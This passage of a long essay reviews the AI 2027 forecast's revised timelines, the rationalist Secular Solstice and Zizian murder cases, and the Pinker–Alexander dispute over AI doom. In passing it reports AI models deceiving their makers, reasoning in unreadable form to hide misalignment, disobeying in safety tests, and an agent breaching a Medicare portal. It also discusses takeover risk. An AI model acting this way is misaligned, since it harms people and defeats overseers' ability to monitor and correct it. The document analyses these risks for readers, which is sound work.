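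|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated. That leaves a range of two and a half years, even if everyone agrees about the trend.

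### Revisions up to November 2026

The group has repeatedly published new forecasts, which are awkward to compare because the milestones have changed. An *Automated Coder* is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. It is somewhat easier to achieve than the superhuman coder milestone used in 2025. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is harder, since it replaces the researchers too.

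| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, 2028 | Superhuman coder, 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Automated Coder, January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 |

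All of the dates except the last are medians. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding than the group had expected. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 alone. Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date will no longer count against the forecasts if governments or companies slow AI down.

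The November change was by far the largest. In August Lifland had given even odds of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and under three months later he expected the harder milestone in 2027. The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

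The group deserves credit for moving its dates in both directions, since a forecast whose date only moves later is usually a bad sign. But in August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance even under the group's most aggressive model, so the model was evidently too confident. For one of its new estimates, the group fitted the same model to the surprising number, which only partly corrects the overconfidence.

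Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that research at Anthropic has sped up but thinks people are reading too much into it. Sceptics mostly doubt the later step from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that is superhuman at everything, which may need data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR's report covers the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about that later step. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. By contrast, Paul Christiano, who in 2022 had argued against Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, now thought an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

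### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The scenario's claims up to late 2026 are definite enough to check.

| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: AI agents appear as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct |
| Mid-2025: a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 74.5 per cent |
| June 2025: the leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this by October |
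| Late 2025: the leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Early 2026: AI starts to automate coding | Correct |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects | No sign of it by August |
| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are six months behind | About right |
| Mid-2026: the leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Not achieved |
| September 2026: the leading company earns $38 billion a year | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

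Most of these verdicts come from the forecast's own authors. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75 per cent, and by August they put it at between 70 and 90 per cent.

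These averages combine predictions that differ greatly in importance. A company's valuation has little to do with whether its AI can do research. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the second half of the story, was at first far behind, at about 17 per cent of the predicted level by the authors' estimate. They had decided that they had overestimated it even at the starting point. Since November it has appeared to be ahead of schedule. The August figure also leaves out several old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly.

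The authors said their biggest error was their forecast of public concern about AI, since the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter answered that people who work on AI all day mostly meet others who care about it. That generally seems right to me about such impressions, though it isn't evidence about how fast the technology is improving.

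### Which forecasters did best

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd looked back in October at 18 months of predictions and counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

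Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median guess of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Of Todd's forecasts, only the one for revenue may turn out too optimistic.

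Todd's review is informal, and anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look accurate after 18 months of unusually fast progress but might do badly in a slow period. Still, the errors were large and mostly in one direction, so someone who dismissed the scenario in 2025 because its pace seemed absurd should now take its authors more seriously about how fast AI will progress.

AI 2027 could be right about how soon superintelligence arrives and still be wrong about extinction. The risk of extinction by a given date is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade two people to raise their estimate of the chance that it is built from 20 to 60 per cent. If one of them thinks it would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, that person's estimate of the risk rises from 10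 to 30 per cent. If the other thinks that chance is 1 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Both estimates of the risk triple, but one is still fifty times the other.

The scenario makes the same point by having two endings. AI progress is identical in both until October 2027, and in one of them people survive. Even if its forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and coding all proved correct up to that month, a reader still would not know which ending to expect. The two chances are not wholly separate, because faster progress leaves less time for alignment work and so may raise $b$. But evidence about $b$ has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests of misbehaving models described earlier. AI 2027 suggests watching whether the AIs that first automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the outlook more hopeful.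 Its Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead think in long strings of numbers that people cannot read.

### How much time a delay buys

When a forecast's dates come from a model, people can ask how a particular decision would change them. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also describes a 14-day "speed limit", during which Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

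*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

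The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay. Research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic still learns most of what it would have learned. A waiting period postpones them for longer because it keeps each new best model out of the research that builds its successor.

The figure of two to three days is the difference between two runs of the same model, one with the delay and one without. Such a difference can be fairly reliable even when neither date is, so the figure may be less absurd than it sounds from a group whose dates had just moved by years. It still depends on the model being right about where progress comes from. Lifland thought it somewhat too low, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The comparison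 between measures is probably more trustworthy than any single number. Lifland concluded that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, which no company can provide alone, and that the United States should pause AI research and try to negotiate an international agreement with China.

### What the story adds

Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons for writing a story, with Agent-4, the stolen model and the leaked memo, instead of publishing only their dates. Working through events in order made them notice connections they had missed, and definite claims let other people check later who was right. The second reason has held up well. The table above contains several plain misses, whereas nobody could have graded a warning that AI might soon become very powerful. Yudkowsky's 1999 timetable was more exact, down to the hour, but almost nothing in it could be tested before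 the final day.

Every detail added to a forecast makes the whole less likely to be true. Ten independent claims that are each 80 per cent likely have only about an 11 per cent chance of all being true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says specific ones are worth working out even when any particular one is improbable.

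Readers tend to feel the opposite. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. The invasion provided a reason for the break, and people judged how coherent the story was instead of how likely it was. *AI 2027* gives reasons for its events throughout, and Alexander's role was to make the story coherent.

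The two endings may also suggest that only two outcomes are possible. Progress might stall for five years, China might never steal the model, or a much weaker AI might cause a disaster that frightens governments into acting. The authors said they had explored many other branches, and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios, but few readers will have looked for those.

Readers who want to use *AI 2027* as a forecast can judge its claims one at a time. They can estimate the probability that AI will replace human researchers at a leading company by the end of 2027, which barely depends on plot details such as leaks to the *New York Times*. They can separately consider whether such an AI would want to deceive its makers. The scenario offers a detailed guess about this, which its authors call speculation.

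## Living with the forecast: the Secular Solstice and the Zizians

Anyone who takes a forecast like *AI 2027* seriously has to decide how to live in the meantime. Every December, many rationalists gather for the Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches about humanity's past and future. Authorities have linked the Zizians, a small group that came out of the movement, to six deaths since 2022. The wider community had shunned the group before any of those deaths. The movement is too loose to expel people formally, but the break was public by November 2019, when police arrested four Zizians at a protest against the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that taught workshops on reasoning.

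### The Secular Solstice

Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had grown up Catholic and become a humanist, held the first Secular Solstice in December 2011. He and 19 friends met in a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. According to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*, the event later spread to places including Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Russia. Arnold once hoped it would become a holiday for atheists in general, but he acknowledges it is now largely a rationalist one.

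The evening opens with cheerful songs, and the organisers dim the lights as the material becomes more sombre. At the darkest point somebody often reads from *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky's essay arguing that nothing in the universe guarantees humanity's survival. The lights then come back up during songs about what people have achieved and might still achieve.

Extinction was therefore part of the ceremony long before 2025, but usually as one danger in a long history. Arnold had left the planning of the Bay Area event to others for years. He took it over again in 2025 because AI was advancing so quickly, and warned on LessWrong that the evening would present human extinction as close at hand. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical essay on the movement, reports that Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent.

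On 6 December nearly 500 people filled a music hall in Berkeley. The guest list included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI. The audience began by singing Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". About halfway through, Arnold sat down in the dark on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought this might be the last Solstice.

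Some of the material came from the nuclear age. Arnold told the audience about the Cold War origins of the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?", and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis on living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis had advised people to be doing sensible and human things when the bomb came. Like Lewis, Miles listed working and teaching among them, but he added calling an elected representative, which implied that the outcome might still depend on his listeners. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening closed with a song by Arnold about people leaving a dying sun.

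### Grieving in advance

Arnold (2025) explained afterwards, in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, that he had wanted to give people a chance to grieve in advance, so that a vague fear would have less power over them, and then to show them several healthy ways of living with the possibility that AI would soon kill everyone. He was not trying to persuade anybody that this was likely. He expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to be as pessimistic as he was, which would leave more than 360 people in the hall who were less so.

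He also wrote that organisers should not use a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe. A ceremony can make extinction feel more likely without offering any new reason to expect it. Someone might arrive thinking the risk is 10 per cent, hear no new argument and leave thinking it is 30 per cent. To find out whether this happened, the organisers would have had to ask people for their estimates before and after, but the feedback form covered how people felt and what they thought of the songs and speeches.

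Arnold took care to reduce the risk of distress. He held three rehearsals, invited people he expected to dislike the theme, and was still changing a speech half an hour before the start. He told the audience they could step outside during the dark part, and later offered refunds and a conversation to anyone who had left feeling worse. He thought his biggest mistake was not saying, when the dark part began, that he had worked to make sure the evening would leave people better off. Some people had walked out before the hopeful part.

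For one participant who stayed to the end, the middle hour brought back grief and anger they thought they had dealt with, and the uplifting part felt like "a pale imitation" of what came before. They had left the 2024 event defiant but left this one angry and sad, which they called "Depression as a service". They were still glad the event had taken place, but concluded that it was not for them. By contrast, Amanda Luce wrote on her blog that she felt seen because the service was for "the AI Doomers", although she had worried that an evening about AI would shut out newcomers.

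Another critic, who had decided not to go, objected to the culture behind the event, saying that the movement's biggest holiday gives people status for being sad in public and that speakers compete to make the audience cry. Arnold took the complaint seriously. He thought rationalists' pessimistic predictions were about right, but that their pessimism could still do harm. For example, they took Covid seriously early, but a year later many were still stuck in group arrangements that were probably too cautious.

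Arnold also regretted that nobody had spoken for people who do not work on existential risk. Several people had considered doing so but withdrew because the mood seemed wrong. Nobody was found to give one speech, which would have told the audience that they did not need to have "a Thing To Do" about the danger. That might have been the most useful advice of the evening for someone who believes the forecast but has no skills to offer a laboratory or a government.

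In a later email to Religion News Service, Arnold reported that a small minority of those who gave feedback had felt alienated or annoyed, and many others had found the event moving or even healing. People who hated it may have been less willing to fill in a form, and nobody followed up with them months later. Arnold thought the event had been important to do once, but he did not want to repeat it because he thought making pessimism about AI the regular theme would be unhealthy.

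### Who the Zizians were

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a group of young people, several of them talented in mathematics or computing, around the blogger Ziz LaSota. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the word and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported in June 2026. The authorities describe LaSota as the leader, but Michelle Zajko, another member, calls her a close friend whom she loves, not her leader.

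News reports agree that the group's main interests were veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) misleadingly calls it an "anti-AI group". LaSota had moved to the Bay Area hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe, and she came to think that the movement's institutions had betrayed that purpose. She also believed that animals matter morally as people do, so an AI that served only human wishes would not have been good enough for her. Journalists who read her blog also found an idea from decision theory, that one should never give in to a threat because giving in invites more.

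Several members lived together, first on boats and later in box trucks. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) traces the decline of one of them, the mathematics student Alexander Leatham, to the 2019 protest at a campground in Sonoma County. LaSota was charged over the same protest, and the authorities allege that she later faked her death to escape the case. By then some rationalists were warning one another about the group.

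### Six deaths and the charges

Read (2025) wrote in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* that the group was implicated in at least six murders. Six people died, but two of them were members of the group. The landlord Curtis Lind shot one, Emma Borhanian, while he was under attack, and a border agent shot the other, Felix Bauckholt, also known as Ophelia. In February 2026 all seven of the accused were in jail awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). The claims below about their conduct are therefore accusations, not court findings.

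| Who died | Date and place | Who faces charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | November 2022, Vallejo, California | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao, over the attack on Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026; Dao's case suspended for competency hearings |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, for murder | Charged in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
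| Curtis Lind | January 2025, Vallejo | Maximilian Snyder, for murder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt | 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; pre-trial disputes in July 2026 |

Prosecutors say that Leatham, Dao and Borhanian attacked Lind with knives and a samurai sword while facing eviction from the Vallejo lot where they kept their trucks. Courthouse News reported that Lind survived with a shattered skull and was due to testify at the trial when he was killed two years later.

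The case against Zajko rests on many pieces of indirect evidence. The Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* (2026) reports that investigators matched cartridge cases from the scene to others found behind her home in Vermont, where she had practised shooting. They also found a list of mistakes on her phone, including leaving the cartridge cases behind. The district attorney thinks she did not act alone. He has accused her of carrying out the shootings, but has also said that if she did not pull the trigger herself, she was aligned with those who did. Investigators believe that LaSota and a third member, Daniel Blank, travelled to Pennsylvania with her that day.

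In Vermont the two sides dispute how the shooting came about. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut got out of the car during a traffic stop and opened fire. They are seeking the death penalty, as WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) reported. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) describes a filing in which the defence argues that agents had been watching the pair for days and stopped them on a pretext. The agents later cited immigration concerns, although they had already established that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa. If the defence is right, the official account of the stop is less credible, but that does not settle who fired first.

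LaSota, Zajko and Blank also face state charges in Maryland for trespassing and for illegal guns and drugs, after a landowner found them living in trucks in the woods in February 2025. Courts postponed the trial more than once, most recently to October 2026. When the San Mateo Daily Journal covered the case in March 2026, none of the three was charged with causing a death. The murder charges announced in June were against Zajko alone. LaSota faces a separate federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she will defend herself in that case.

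### How much AI had to do with it

The suggested motives for the killings are mostly ordinary. The attack on Lind followed a dispute with tenants, and his death removed a witness. Zajko was estranged from her parents and had quarrelled with her mother about religion and veganism. Unnamed sources told The Inquirer that she might have expected to inherit several million dollars, though the newspaper describes the motive as unclear. The Vermont shooting began with a traffic stop. Nobody has alleged that any victim was killed to prevent an AI catastrophe.

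Beliefs about AI could still have mattered earlier. They helped bring the members together and made their quarrel with other rationalists seem enormously important. People who think everyone's survival is at stake can persuade themselves that rent, the law and other people's safety are minor by comparison. Yudkowsky foresaw this kind of reasoning and in 2022 warned against desperate and unethical schemes, even though he was almost certain of doom.

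The decision theory may have been more dangerous than the forecast. The argument for refusing blackmail, which came up in the dispute over Roko's basilisk, works only if refusal makes threats less likely. Let $t_1$ be the chance of facing a threat for someone known to resist, and $t_0$ the chance for someone known to give in. If resisting costs $f$ and giving in costs $y$, a policy of always resisting is better when

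$$t_1 f < t_0\, y.$$

If a blackmailer can read minds and picks only people who will pay, $t_1$ is zero and resisting has no downside. A landlord who is owed rent or an officer making a traffic stop cannot read minds and will probably act the same way whoever is involved. Then $t_1$ and $t_0$ are about equal, and resistance makes sense only if its consequences are better than those of giving in. Fighting an eviction with a sword has far worse consequences than moving a truck. Applying the rule to landlords and police would badly misuse it, although no court has established that any of the defendants reasoned like this.

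Mental illness is another possible factor, but there is little evidence about it. A California judge suspended Dao's case over competency, and a federal judge granted a request by LaSota's lawyers for an evaluation. Competency proceedings assess whether defendants can understand the case and help their lawyers, not what their state of mind was years earlier or whether a belief about AI caused it. The Independent reported that Dao gave the name "Joshua of Nazareth" in court, but by then Dao had been in jail for a long time.

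### How rationalists explain such groups

In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who led the 2024 Solstice, counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that had grown up inside the community, and looked for common causes. Most of the groups did much less harm than the Zizians, and some did none. In Brennan's view, Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise that readers who master an art of thinking can join the few people who will shape humanity's future. That promise appeals to people who feel lost, and they may look for a teacher who can fulfill it. The trouble grew when members lived and worked together, lost touch with outsiders and spent much of their time examining one another's minds.

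Isolation fits what is known of the Zizians. Zajko gave up her research in 2021 and moved to rural Vermont, where she lived with other members and had fewer colleagues and friends outside the group to tell her if a plan was mad. But isolation can also result from a group's alarming behaviour. People shunned by a community are left to talk mostly to one another, so shunning may protect the community while making the group worse. Rationalists had few better choices after the protest of 2019, and nobody knows whether staying in contact would have prevented anything.

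The Solstice audience is some evidence that the forecast alone does not make people violent. It included some of the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone, and they responded by singing, taking jobs in AI safety and writing to politicians. Most also had careers, friends and a place in a community that wanted them. The Zizians differed from them in so many ways that comparing the two groups cannot show which difference mattered.

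### Why two cases cannot give a rate of harm

The seven defendants and the two dead members make nine people. Turning that into a rate requires knowing how many people share the belief. Nine is about one in 560 if 5,000 people do, and about one in 56,000 if 500,000 do. Both totals are guesses, because the count depends on whether "believers" means the people who organise their lives around AI risk or everyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

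The nine also influenced one another, so they are closer to one event than to nine. A single event is very weak evidence of how often to expect others like it. If such violent groups form independently and at random, seeing exactly one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

Even an exact rate would not show that the belief caused the harm. To show that, researchers would need to compare believers with people of similar age, temperament and isolation who do not expect an AI catastrophe. They would also need to look for less visible effects, such as lost sleep, abandoned degrees or a decision not to have children. Journalists write about the Zizians because people died and about the Solstice because it is a striking public event, and neither kind of story covers people who read the forecasts alone and stop making plans.

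The 2016 LessWrong survey about Roko's basilisk came closer to what is needed because it also counted people who had never worried. A similar survey about AI forecasts, repeated with the same people over several years, could show whether their mental health gets worse after they come to expect a catastrophe, or whether anxious people are more likely to expect one.

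## The public dispute of autumn 2026: Pinker, Alexander and the laboratories' own warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post reached a mass audience, whereas the Solstice and the Zizians had been curiosities of one subculture. Hopkins's personal newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) put the post's views at 104 million by the following day.

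Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger personally thought it more than 10 per cent likely that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Ord had also given odds of one in ten, but over a century rather than a decade.

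Coxon's complaint was narrower than most of the headlines suggested. He said the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but Stanciuc notes that he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Other insiders soon gave similar warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October the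 safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance at about 50 per cent (Irving, 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about that, but he defended Coxon by correcting several false stories about his career. He also distinguished what Coxon knew first-hand from what he could only guess. The same distinction should be applied to all these statements. Someone who has worked at two laboratories is a good witness to what colleagues believe and how they behave under pressure, but that experience gives much less insight into whether a machine that nobody has built would kill everyone.

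### Letters instead of a debate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had doubted AI doom in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate six days later. He thought such debates reward put-downs and their results depend on who turns up to vote, and that bets should be about predictions people can check. He praised Alexander warmly and apologised for any offence, but still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. On 6 October Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He wrote that he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable.

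Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came out on 23 November. It opens with the "race" ending of *AI 2027* and remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. This confuses two dates. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman AI, but the killing in the passage Pinker quotes happens in mid-2030.

### What intelligence is

Pinker argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, whatever its design.

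Alexander replied that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the series will eventually surpass humans. He also disputed the idea that abilities are separate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

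Alexander then went through Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the two had joined a dispute over whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 did the addition easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time Alexander wrote, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

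Alexander's argument has a logical gap, because a series can rise forever without passing a given level, as 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on never reaches 1. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, but answers that nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human ability. In mathematics it plainly did not level off there, since AI has solved problems that nobody had been able to solve. Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong about whether AI would keep improving.

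Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. Even a brilliant machine has to wait for cells to grow and for materials to fail. This counts against stories in which an AI invents molecular weapons by thought alone, and it resembles the doubt some forecasters have about the final step to superintelligence. It offers little reassurance about dangers that need no new science, such as an AI breaking into computers, where it gets the results of its experiments in seconds.

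### Whether an AI would want to do harm

Since 2018 Pinker has argued that people confuse intelligence with ambition because the most intelligent creatures they know are products of natural selection, which favoured competitors. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers on the Alignment Forum quoted the phrase under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* and objected that he seemed not to know the argument he was attacking.

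Pinker and MIRI both hold that intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker concludes that a machine will have only the goals its designers give it. MIRI answers with its old argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and adds that designers do not know how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, attributes this last belief to Alexander as well.

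Pinker singles out the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns people into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. In *Enlightenment Now* he called such stories self-refuting, because a machine clever enough to conquer the world would understand what its makers meant. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, but Claude Mythos 5's attacks in the British tests of 2026 are evidence that an AI can understand what people mean and still disobey.

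The security writer Korman (2026) draws a different lesson from such cases. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman considers the danger mundane and thinks the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". He may be right about the remedy, since ordinary security would stop many such breaches. But a mundane failure can also be an early sign of something worse. To judge whether this one was, investigators would have to find out why the agent did it and whether the behaviour becomes more common as models improve.

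### Whether the odds mean anything

According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points".

The estimates that circulated that autumn certainly do not all answer the same question.

| Who | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
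| Nanda | At least 10% | AI leads to extinction, no date |
| Alexander | 20 to 33% | AI wipes out humanity, no date |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, no date |
| Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone, no date |

Lists of p(doom) figures make this worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 46 per cent for Christiano. That number comes from a 2023 post, in which he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20 per cent. For Geoffrey Hinton, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50 per cent.

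Pinker's phrase fits the variation in Alexander's estimates less well than it seems to. A one-in-five chance means odds of 1 to 4, and one in three means odds of 1 to 2. By Bayes' theorem, one piece of evidence that is twice as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it is not would raise someone's estimate from one in five to one in three. A thoughtful person could easily move that far in a year of news, and would hardly need to change policy because of it.

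The spread between experts is far more damaging. At one end of the same list is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.9 per cent, and at the other is Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, at less than 0.01. The ratio of their odds is at least

$$\frac{0.999/0.001}{0.0001/0.9999} \approx 10^{7}.$$

People who have read the same papers give estimates that differ by a factor of ten million. At most one of these estimates can be close to right, so expertise evidently does not keep people from being badly wrong.

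Giving up numbers would not remove the problem, though. Robbins reports that both men want AI regulated and neither wants it banned. Anyone who takes that position has judged the danger large enough to justify regulation but not a ban. Pinker therefore also relies on a rough probability, and readers could test his judgement more easily if he stated it.

In 2023 Pinker made a broader complaint about method, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that the worriers build a long chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", without reference to real AI or to the history of technology. This was a fair description of much of the movement's writing before 2010, but it is less fair now that laboratories and governments run experiments on several steps in that chain.

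### Whether talk of doom does harm

According to the subtitle of Pinker's open letter, the dangers of AI are real, but "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *Enlightenment Now*, he had worried that people who keep hearing about one apocalypse after another may come to think humanity is finished and see no point in making sacrifices to save it. He also thought that imaginary dangers use up money and attention.

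Zach Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, accepted the worry about resources but said it begged the question. People should spend money on the danger if it is serious and not otherwise, and past false alarms cannot show whether it is. Causing distress is likewise justified if the warning is correct, as when a doctor tells a patient about a tumour.

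Even a true warning could backfire if it made people fatalistic, but there is little sign of this among people who work on AI. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. However, these employees have more influence over the outcome than most people, so they may be less likely than others to feel helpless.

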